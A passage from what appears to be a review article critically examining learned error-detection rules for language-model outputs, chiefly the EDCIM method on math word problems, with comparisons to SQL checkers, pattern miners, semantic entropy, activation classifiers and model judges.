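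Yang and colleagues trained on a tenth of each dataset. This gave them 100 examples from DRAW-1K and about 850 from their second dataset, GSM-8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They consider 100 examples sufficient for DRAW-1K, but their results suggest that was too few to keep false alarms within the budget. At ε = 0.1, the reported scores imply that false alarms made up 18% of the test problems on DRAW-1K and 11% on GSM-8K. With only 100 examples and many narrow intervals to choose from, some intervals will look safe by luck.

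With larger training sets on DRAW-1K, the accuracy gain shrank slightly, from 11.5 points with 10% of the data to 10.4 points with 90%. The paper concludes that a small sample is enough. The gain may have been larger with less data simply because rules learned from fewer examples flag more problems, so GPT-4o revises more answers.

### Comparison with revising everything

The main competing method comes from *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023). In its mathematical version, a language model writes a program, receives the result or error message from running it, then criticises and revises the program, up to four times. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM-8K from 72.5% to 78.2%. Accuracy reached 83.9% when the model revised only the wrong answers. Knowing which answers to revise therefore doubled the gain, which is a strong argument for a good error detector.

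Yang and colleagues adapted CRITIC to equations, using Phi-3 to write the first version and GPT-4o to revise it once. CRITIC's published algorithm can stop when the critique indicates that the answer is correct, although Yang and colleagues write that it assumes every answer is wrong. Producing the critique takes a call to the model either way, so it is reasonable to count one GPT-4o call per problem for CRITIC.

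The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share of problems sent to GPT-4o in brackets. The random row is calculated and the others are reported.

| System | DRAW-1K | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, one answer | 75.2 (0%) | 52.2 (0%) |
| Phi-3, majority of ten answers | 78.8 (0%) | 60.4 (0%) |
| Phi-3, majority of the solvable answers | 81.9 (0%) | 61.7 (0%) |
| Phi-3, with random problems revised | 81 (36%) | 66 (43%) |
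| EDCIM | 85.7 (36%) | 74.4 (43%) |
| CRITIC | 91.4 (100%) | 83.8 (100%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 91.6 (100%) | 84.4 (100%) |

Revising a random 36% of the DRAW-1K problems should give 36% of CRITIC's improvement, for a score of 75.2 + 0.36 × (91.4 − 75.2) = 81.0. EDCIM scores about 5 points higher than random selection would on DRAW-1K and 8 points higher on GSM-8K, so its choice of problems is clearly better than chance.

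Yang and colleagues also state that EDCIM keeps over 90% of the accuracy of full revision (CRITIC) while revising about a third of the cases. This holds on DRAW-1K, where EDCIM's accuracy of 85.7% is 94% of CRITIC's 91.4%. On GSM-8K, EDCIM keeps 89% of CRITIC's accuracy and revises 43% of the problems. The measure is also too lenient, because Phi-3 alone reaches 82% of CRITIC's accuracy on DRAW-1K without any revision. EDCIM achieves 65% of CRITIC's improvement over Phi-3 on DRAW-1K and 70% on GSM-8K.

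Majority voting among Phi-3's own answers is a more serious competitor to EDCIM. EDCIM needs ten answers per problem for its diversity conditions, but it apparently revises a single answer rather than the majority answer, since a perfect detector in the same study flags 24.8% of the DRAW-1K problems, exactly Phi-3's error rate with one answer. If the majority of the solvable answers were used instead, and a random 36% of problems were sent to GPT-4o and revised as accurately as in CRITIC, accuracy on DRAW-1K would be about 85.3%, almost the same as EDCIM's. The corresponding figure for GSM-8K is 71.2%, about 3 points below EDCIM's.

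Results without GPT-4o are similarly mixed. When Phi-3 revised its own flagged equations, EDCIM reached 78.8% on DRAW-1K, below the 81.9% from the vote among solvable answers. On GSM-8K it reached 66.2%, higher than both that vote and the Phi-3 version of CRITIC.

### Separating the rules from the solvability check

EDCIM flags a problem if a learned rule fires or the equations have no solution. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues test the two checks separately, with GPT-4o as the reviser. Each cell gives the share of problems revised, the error F1 and the final accuracy.

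| Detector | DRAW-1K | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100%, 0.40, 91.6% | 100%, 0.65, 84.4% |
| Solvability check only | 13%, 0.71, 86.1% | 21%, 0.64, 69.5% |
| Learned rules only | 28%, 0.36, 83.5% | 31%, 0.67, 70.2% |
| Both (EDCIM) | 36%, 0.59, 85.7% | 43%, 0.71, 74.4% |
| Perfect detector | 25%, 1.00, 93.4% | 48%, 1.00, 86.4% |

On DRAW-1K, the solvability check alone gives slightly higher accuracy than the full system with about a third of the GPT-4o calls. It also needs only one answer from Phi-3 instead of ten, and no labelled examples. The difference in accuracy is about 4 problems out of 900, so the rules may not have lowered accuracy, but the extra calls they caused brought no measurable benefit. Used alone, the rules had a lower error F1 than flagging everything.

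On GSM-8K, the learned rules raise accuracy from 69.5% to 74.4%, but they also send another 22% of the problems to GPT-4o, and any extra revision helps. Choosing the same number of problems at random from the 79% that passed the solvability check would have raised accuracy to about 73.7%, so the rules add less than one point over chance. On DRAW-1K, the same calculation gives 87.6% for random selection, higher than EDCIM's actual 85.7%.

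Most of EDCIM's advantage over random revision thus comes from a test that isn't learned. Yang and colleagues conclude that combining the two parts gives the most accurate correction, but this is true only on GSM-8K. "The equations have no solution" would be a good condition for a rule, and the learner would surely select it. The result is therefore evidence against the learned intervals but not against using rules to check equations.

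The written feedback also had a small effect. With the worked example but no feedback about the particular problem, accuracy was 83.7% on DRAW-1K and 73.2% on GSM-8K. Adding the broken rules and their suggestions, but not the solvability message, raised these figures by 0.5 and 0.7 points. Removing the worked example from the full prompt lowered accuracy by about 4 points on both datasets. Yang and colleagues write that the fixed prompt performed worst, but in their results the prompt without the worked example did.

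One hand-written correction helped GPT-4o more than the specific reasons for each flag did. This result weakens the case for readable rules in this setting, since a stronger model can often find the fault without being told where it is.

### Why a detector can be wrong half the time

In another run on DRAW-1K, with ε = 0.06, the flags had a precision of only 0.488, yet final accuracy was 87.7%. Shakarian cites these figures to argue for judging an error signal by the whole system's performance. The argument is reasonable, because a false alarm in EDCIM triggers a call to GPT-4o but usually doesn't make a correct answer wrong. Of the correct answers flagged by mistake, 92.5% were still correct after GPT-4o revised them, and GPT-4o also fixed 75.7% of the flagged answers that were wrong.

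These rates explain the final accuracy almost exactly. In this run, the detector caught 74.7% of the errors and flagged about 26% of the correct answers. The formula that Polat and colleagues used for chemistry gives an error rate of

$$0.248\,(1 - 0.747 \times 0.757) + 0.752 \times 0.26 \times 0.075 \approx 0.122$$

or an accuracy of about 87.8%. The first term is the errors that remain, and the second is the correct answers that revision spoils.

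Final accuracy is a weak test of a detector. At the same rates, revision improves accuracy as long as at least 9% of the flags are right, since 0.09 × 0.757 roughly equals 0.91 × 0.075. Random flags on DRAW-1K are right 25% of the time, so they would also improve accuracy. GPT-4o solves 91.6% of the problems by itself, so a system that calls it often will be fairly accurate no matter how it chooses when to call. Comparing detectors at the same number of calls is a better test.

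Using fewer types of rule made the flags more precise. With only the conditions on equation structure, precision was 0.761, GPT-4o revised 19.8% of the problems, and accuracy was 86.0%. Adding symbol counts and diversity measures nearly doubled the number of calls to GPT-4o and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Revising the same number of extra problems at random would have raised it by about 1.3 points.

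ε gives the user some control over the number of calls, and Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the two. It doesn't set the number directly, however. Across their experiments, ε = 0.06 led to revision of 38% of the DRAW-1K problems and ε = 0.1 to only 36%, so something else must have differed between the runs. Shakarian (2026), in *Artificial Metacognition*, describes EDCIM's control of computing effort as mainly a side effect of correction, because the system doesn't reason about how much computing is available.

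Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, instead triggered revision with small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2. The classifiers predicted with over 80% accuracy whether an addition step in a word problem would be right. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without spoiling any correct ones. EDCIM's solver already prevents arithmetic errors, and the classifiers need access to the model's internals. But the low repair rate suggests that much of EDCIM's success depends on having a stronger model do the revising.

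*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) instead used prompts that made 8-billion-parameter models plan, monitor and evaluate their own work, and the number of successful self-corrections tripled. That approach could be a useful baseline for the Phi-3-only version of EDCIM, which also doesn't use a stronger model.

### Equations that are closer but still wrong

Yang and colleagues also measured whether revision brought the equations closer to the correct ones. They calculated distance by averaging the differences in numerical solutions, parse tree size and number of operators. Revision generally moved flagged equations closer, even in many cases where the final answer stayed wrong.

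Two of the three parts of the distance measure depend only on the equations' size. Both would treat x + y = 5 and x − y = 5 as identical, because the equations have the same number of operators and equally large trees. When Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other distance measures, the result for answers that stayed wrong depended on the measure. A smaller distance doesn't help a user who sees only the solver's answer. It might save time for a person who repairs the equations by hand, but the study doesn't test this.

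### Better models make fewer errors to catch

Phi-3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and stronger models had replaced them by the time Yang and colleagues published the study in November 2025. They describe performance on the two datasets as nearly saturated. They also mention early signs that EDCIM can improve stronger models, and they plan to test it on the harder MATH dataset. The accuracy figures are of little use for judging current models, but the choice between a cheap model and an expensive one still matters to anyone who processes millions of problems.

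A better base model would need much more precise rules. If a model were wrong on 5% of problems instead of 25%, and the rates of detection, false alarms and repair stayed the same as in the ε = 0.06 run, the system would revise about 28% of the problems. Only 13% of its flags would be right, and accuracy would rise by about one point. With an error rate below about 3%, revision would spoil more answers than it repaired. A stronger reviser would probably spoil fewer, but most of the answers it was given would still be correct already.

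## Language-model errors beyond equations

Unlike a set of equations, a biography has no solution to compute and few parts that a program can usefully count. The same is often true of transcripts from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Learned rules could work on such output if people can agree on which outputs are wrong, a program can compute the rules' conditions from the output, and those conditions still correlate with errors after the task or the model changes.

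### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, the reference answer is "Canberra", and a model answers "Canberra, which lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne". A labeller checking faithfulness to the reference rejects this answer, because the reference doesn't support the claim about location. A labeller checking factual correctness accepts it, because under that standard an answer is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim.

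Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this choice matters. One person labelled 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, and a second person labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B. Its agreement with the first person was 0.31 when the prompt described faithfulness and 0.78 when it described factual correctness.

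The faithfulness prompt made GPT-5.4 reject 110 of the 166 Llama answers and 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had accepted. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, and its agreement on the Llama answers rose only from 0.71 to 0.76.

Such labels can harm a rule learner more than random mistakes would. A judge that rejects true details will mostly reject long answers, so the learner may adopt "the answer has more than 40 words" as a condition. The rule would also score well on test data labelled by the same judge. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

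*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects errors as well as more sophisticated methods do, because wrong answers tend to be longer. A rule that checks length would need very little computation. But a language model judged which answers were wrong for that finding, so some of the effect may come from its judgments.

Errors in code are easier to label because one can run the code. Labeling an agent's errors is harder, since a failed run may contain dozens of steps and the outcome doesn't show which one went wrong. In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a language model both the failed run and a correct run of the same task, and ask it for the root cause of the failure. This requires a correct run for every training task.

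### Conditions that a program can compute

Database queries are probably the kind of language-model output most similar to equations. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) checks queries that language models write from questions in English. For a question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch, the model's query filtered for a value that matched no rows, so it returned 0 instead of 26. The database ran the query without reporting an error, but a program can check the condition "a filter matches no rows" by reading the database's query plan.

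SQLens uses 14 conditions, nine from the database and five from a language model that checks for problems such as an ambiguous column. It estimates how reliable each condition is from the pattern of agreement among them, without true labels, and trains a classifier on the result instead of joining the conditions with "or".

Gong and colleagues compared SQLens with asking the language model to judge its own query, either by answering yes or no or by giving the probability that the query was right. They tested four query-writing systems, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table also gives AUROC, the ranking score Tan and colleagues used, on which guessing scores 0.5. The error rates and the scores for flagging every query follow from the published accuracy figures.

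| System | Error rate | F1: SQLens | F1: yes-or-no self-check | F1: flag everything | AUROC: SQLens | AUROC: self-rated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 41% | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DIN-SQL | 61% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| MAC-SQL | 40% | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| CHESS | 32% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

SQLens has a far higher error F1 than the self-check, but on three of the four systems, flagging every query would have scored slightly higher still. On those three systems, the model's self-rated probabilities ranked the queries about as well as SQLens did. At the study's threshold of 0.5, these probabilities catch only 3% to 18% of the errors, because the model rates most of its own queries as probably right. A better threshold would remove much of the gap in F1. SQLens's readable conditions are clearly better only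 on DIN-SQL.

The conditions helped more with repair. For MAC-SQL, SQLens fixed 78 wrong queries and broke 18 correct ones, while prompting the model to debug its query without further information fixed 39 and broke 27. In EDCIM, by contrast, specific feedback made little difference. SQLens can identify the faulty clause and the tables that should replace it, which is more useful than feedback such as "too many equations". It also repairs a query over several rounds, so extra calls to the model may explain part of its advantage.

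Rules for free text can use the words it contains. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) presents PREMISE, an algorithm that finds combinations of words associated with a model's mistakes. For a model that answers questions about photographs, it found "how many", "on top of", and "what" together with "color", "colors" or "colour", without anyone having to propose counting or colour as a candidate.

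PREMISE treats the search as data compression. Suppose a word occurs in n of N questions, with n₋ of these among the N₋ questions that the model got wrong and n₊ among the N₊ that it got right. Recording the word's occurrences separately for the two groups saves this many bits:

$$\log_2\binom{N}{n} - \log_2\binom{N_-}{n_-} - \log_2\binom{N_+}{n_+}$$

If the model gets 100 of 200 questions wrong and the word occurs in 20, of which 18 are wrong, the saving is 90.4 − 77.0 = 13.4 bits. If 10 of the 20 are wrong and 10 are right, the saving is 2.4 bits. PREMISE keeps a pattern only if it saves more bits than its own description takes, and it also applies a significance test. DetRuleLearn has no comparable protection against coincidences, and would need some if every word in a large vocabulary became a candidate condition.

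In a second test, a model that labels names in text had an F1 of 0.93 on the dataset it was built for and 0.61 on a broader one. PREMISE found 190 patterns in its errors. Some, such as "God" and "Jesus", led to Bible passages in which nobody had labelled the names, so the labels were wrong, not the model. Hedderich and colleagues then retrained the model on five sentences for each of the 50 best patterns. This raised F1 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences, so the patterns evidently help find useful training data. The study doesn't measure how well they would flag errors in new text.

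*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later used PREMISE to compare language-model texts from two prompts or two model versions, so the patterns describe changes rather than errors. One could instead use the same algorithm to compare right and wrong answers, but it would need a fair number of them. When 80% of the doctors in one set of stories were men and 50% in the other, PREMISE detected the difference with 50 stories per set but not with 10. It did not detect a difference of 60% against 50%.

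Factual errors pose a more basic obstacle because they can look just like correct answers. If a model is asked for Australia's capital, "Sydney" is as ordinary a word as "Canberra", and a wrong date looks like a right one. Words in the question can identify a topic on which the model often fails, but they can't separate wrong answers from right ones within that topic.

Another option is to describe the topic in a sentence. *EvalTree* (2025) defines a weakness profile as a set of such descriptions, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". A description can serve as a condition only once a person or another model decides whether a new question fits it.

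In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses and asked them when they would use it. Eighteen got better at anticipating the model's failures, though practice may have helped, since they saw the same 20 questions before and after the teaching. But on questions about moral scenarios, the participants' accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

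### When the task or the model changes

The results for individual SQLens conditions partly test whether a condition transfers between systems. The condition "a filter matches no rows" caught 47% of DIN-SQL's errors but only 8% of MAC-SQL's and 11% of CHESS's, even though all three systems use the same language model. CHESS retrieves relevant context before it writes a query, which may prevent many mistakes of this kind. The condition's precision varied less, at 96%, 76% and 81% respectively.

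Whenever any of the 14 conditions held for a system's queries, those queries were wrong more often than the system's queries overall, so the condition was error detecting by the definition used for EDR. This is encouraging, but the share of errors that a condition caught often varied a lot between systems. The result also doesn't test whether a complete rule learned on one system works on another.

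Better models have fewer concentrated weaknesses. Stringham and colleagues grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they require and looked for groups in which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong, which corresponds to a rule confidence of at least one third. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, containing 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, containing 11.2%. Similarly, on questions about photographs, PREMISE found counting errors in both an older and a newer model, but patterns about colour and position only in the older one.

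A new version can also change a model's wording for no obvious reason. Hedderich and colleagues compared stories about a doctor's day from GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer GPT-4o-mini, and found that over 60% of GPT-4o-mini's stories mentioned oatmeal for breakfast. A condition based on particular words could start or stop holding after such an update, whether or not the model had become more accurate.

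RIMRULE provides the best evidence that lessons from mistakes can transfer, although its rules guide an agent rather than flag its errors. A language model writes if-then rules from failed runs. One rule, for example, is to work out a complicated family relationship one person at a time. The system keeps a rule only if it helps on the task that produced it, then prunes and generalises the collection with a compression criterion like the one in PREMISE. For each new task, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's prompt.

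Rules learned from Llama 3.2's failures raised its accuracy on tasks with unfamiliar tools from 35.1% to 43.1% on one benchmark and from 45.0% to 48.5% on another. The first gain is only about four tasks, since that test set has 51. The same rules also improved other models' accuracy in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. In the sixth, GPT-4o's accuracy on the first benchmark fell from 58.1% to 57.4%.

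These results don't carry over directly to error detection. Advice to proceed step by step does little harm to an agent that would have done so anyway, but an error flag raised in the same situation would be a false alarm.

### Semantic entropy, activation classifiers and model judges

Other detectors for language models use no hand-written conditions. Semantic entropy extends the idea behind EDCIM's diversity conditions from numbers to text. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. The detector then computes the entropy over the groups. Activation classifiers, like those that Sun and colleagues trained on arithmetic steps, predict errors from the language model's internal activations. A judge is a language model that reads and assesses the answer.

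*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. SAPLMA is a classifier that uses the model's activations. In self-evaluation, the model judges its own answer.

| Detector | Question answering | Code | Tool calls |
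|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.68–0.77 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.60–0.79 |
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.86–0.93 |

The activation classifier does best on questions and tool calls but is not clearly better than the other detectors on code. Like EDR, it needs labelled examples, and it also needs access to the model's internals. The performance of all the detectors varies between models and tasks, so transfer is also a problem for them. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label every dataset, including the two code datasets, which come with tests that could have checked whether the code was correct.

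Results also differ widely between studies. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.88 on trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, ahead of two activation classifiers at 0.72 and 0.81, but only 0.69 on a medical dataset. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.82 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features, a gap that supports combining signals.

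*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for activation classifiers on HaluEval-QA and 0.90 to 0.93 on a harder dataset. No method based on repeated answers exceeded 0.55. The near-perfect score is somewhat suspect because HaluEval supplies ready-made wrong answers. If the study used those, the classifiers may have learned to recognise how they are written, and the model's repeated answers would be of little use for judging the correctness of text it didn't produce.

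Judges can explain their verdicts, which weakens one of the main arguments for rules. Shakarian lists critique models as a separate kind of error cue alongside the consistency checks used in EDR. These models learn from flawed language-model output and give feedback in words. GPT-5.4 had the reference answer when its verdicts closely matched those of human labellers, so that agreement is not a fair guide to how well a judge detects errors in practice.

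No study appears to compare learned error detection rules directly with any of these three methods on free text. None of the 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* is a learned rule. The SQLens results come closest, but they compare a weighted combination of conditions with a model that judges its own work, and they cover database queries.

### When errors are rare

Like EDCIM, all these detectors become harder to use as models improve. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, r the share of errors that the detector catches, and f the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. Its error precision is

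$$\frac{r\,e}{r\,e + f\,(1-e)}$$

A detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct outputs is much less precise when errors are rare. If a quarter of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 200 errors and about 38 correct outputs, for a precision of 84%. If only 1% are wrong, it flags 8 errors and about 50 correct outputs, and precision falls to 14%. To get back to 84%, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.15%. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop in precision because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

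Learning the rules also takes more labelled examples when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the 100 labelled examples that EDCIM used on DRAW-1K would contain one error on average. Collecting 25 errors would take about 2,500 labelled outputs, and confirming a false-alarm rate as low as 0.15% would take even more.

Automatic labelling wouldn't solve this. Even with the better prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 20 of the 166 correct Llama answers, or 12%. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, it would label about 119 correct outputs as errors. More than nine in ten of the outputs labelled as errors would then be correct, and the learned rules would mostly describe GPT-5.4's mistakes.

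False alarms accumulate in long agent transcripts. If a detector checks each of 50 steps and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, independently of each other, 92% of faultless runs will contain at least one flag. A rule for agents would therefore need a very low false-alarm rate at each step, or need to judge the whole run at once.

### Logic, planning and program synthesis

Yang and colleagues argue that their approach applies broadly to structured outputs, including those in logic, combinatorial optimisation and program synthesis. In these tasks, as in mathematics, a language model translates a description into a formal language, and a program can parse the result, measure its complexity and often run it. Yang and colleagues don't mention planning, but it has the same structure when the plan consists of defined actions. A condition for flagging an error might be that the plan uses an object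 before picking it up.

The argument gives stronger support for the claim that conditions can be computed in these fields than for the claim that learned rules are worth adding, because these fields already have programs that check outputs. A planner's simulator can reject an impossible action without any training data, much as the solvability check did in EDCIM. In theorem proving, which Yang and colleagues list as future work, a proof checker determines whether a formal proof is valid. Learned rules would be useful only for errors that pass such checks, such as a valid proof of the wrong statement or a program that doesn't do what the user asked.

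Conditions for these errors are also the hardest to think of. Experts still choose the candidate conditions by hand, though Yang and colleagues hope to automate this step. Choosing them by hand takes a lot of work. SQLens uses 14 conditions for one query language, based on experience with several kinds of database workload, and its AUROC is still below 0.65 for three of the four systems.

Language models could propose the candidates instead. RIMRULE already has them write rules from failed runs. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problems that various models had got wrong and asked what those problems had in common. Its descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5 on a scale where 4 is a strong match with the known weaknesses and 5 is a perfect one, which is promising but uneven. A learner would still have to test each proposal against labelled outputs.
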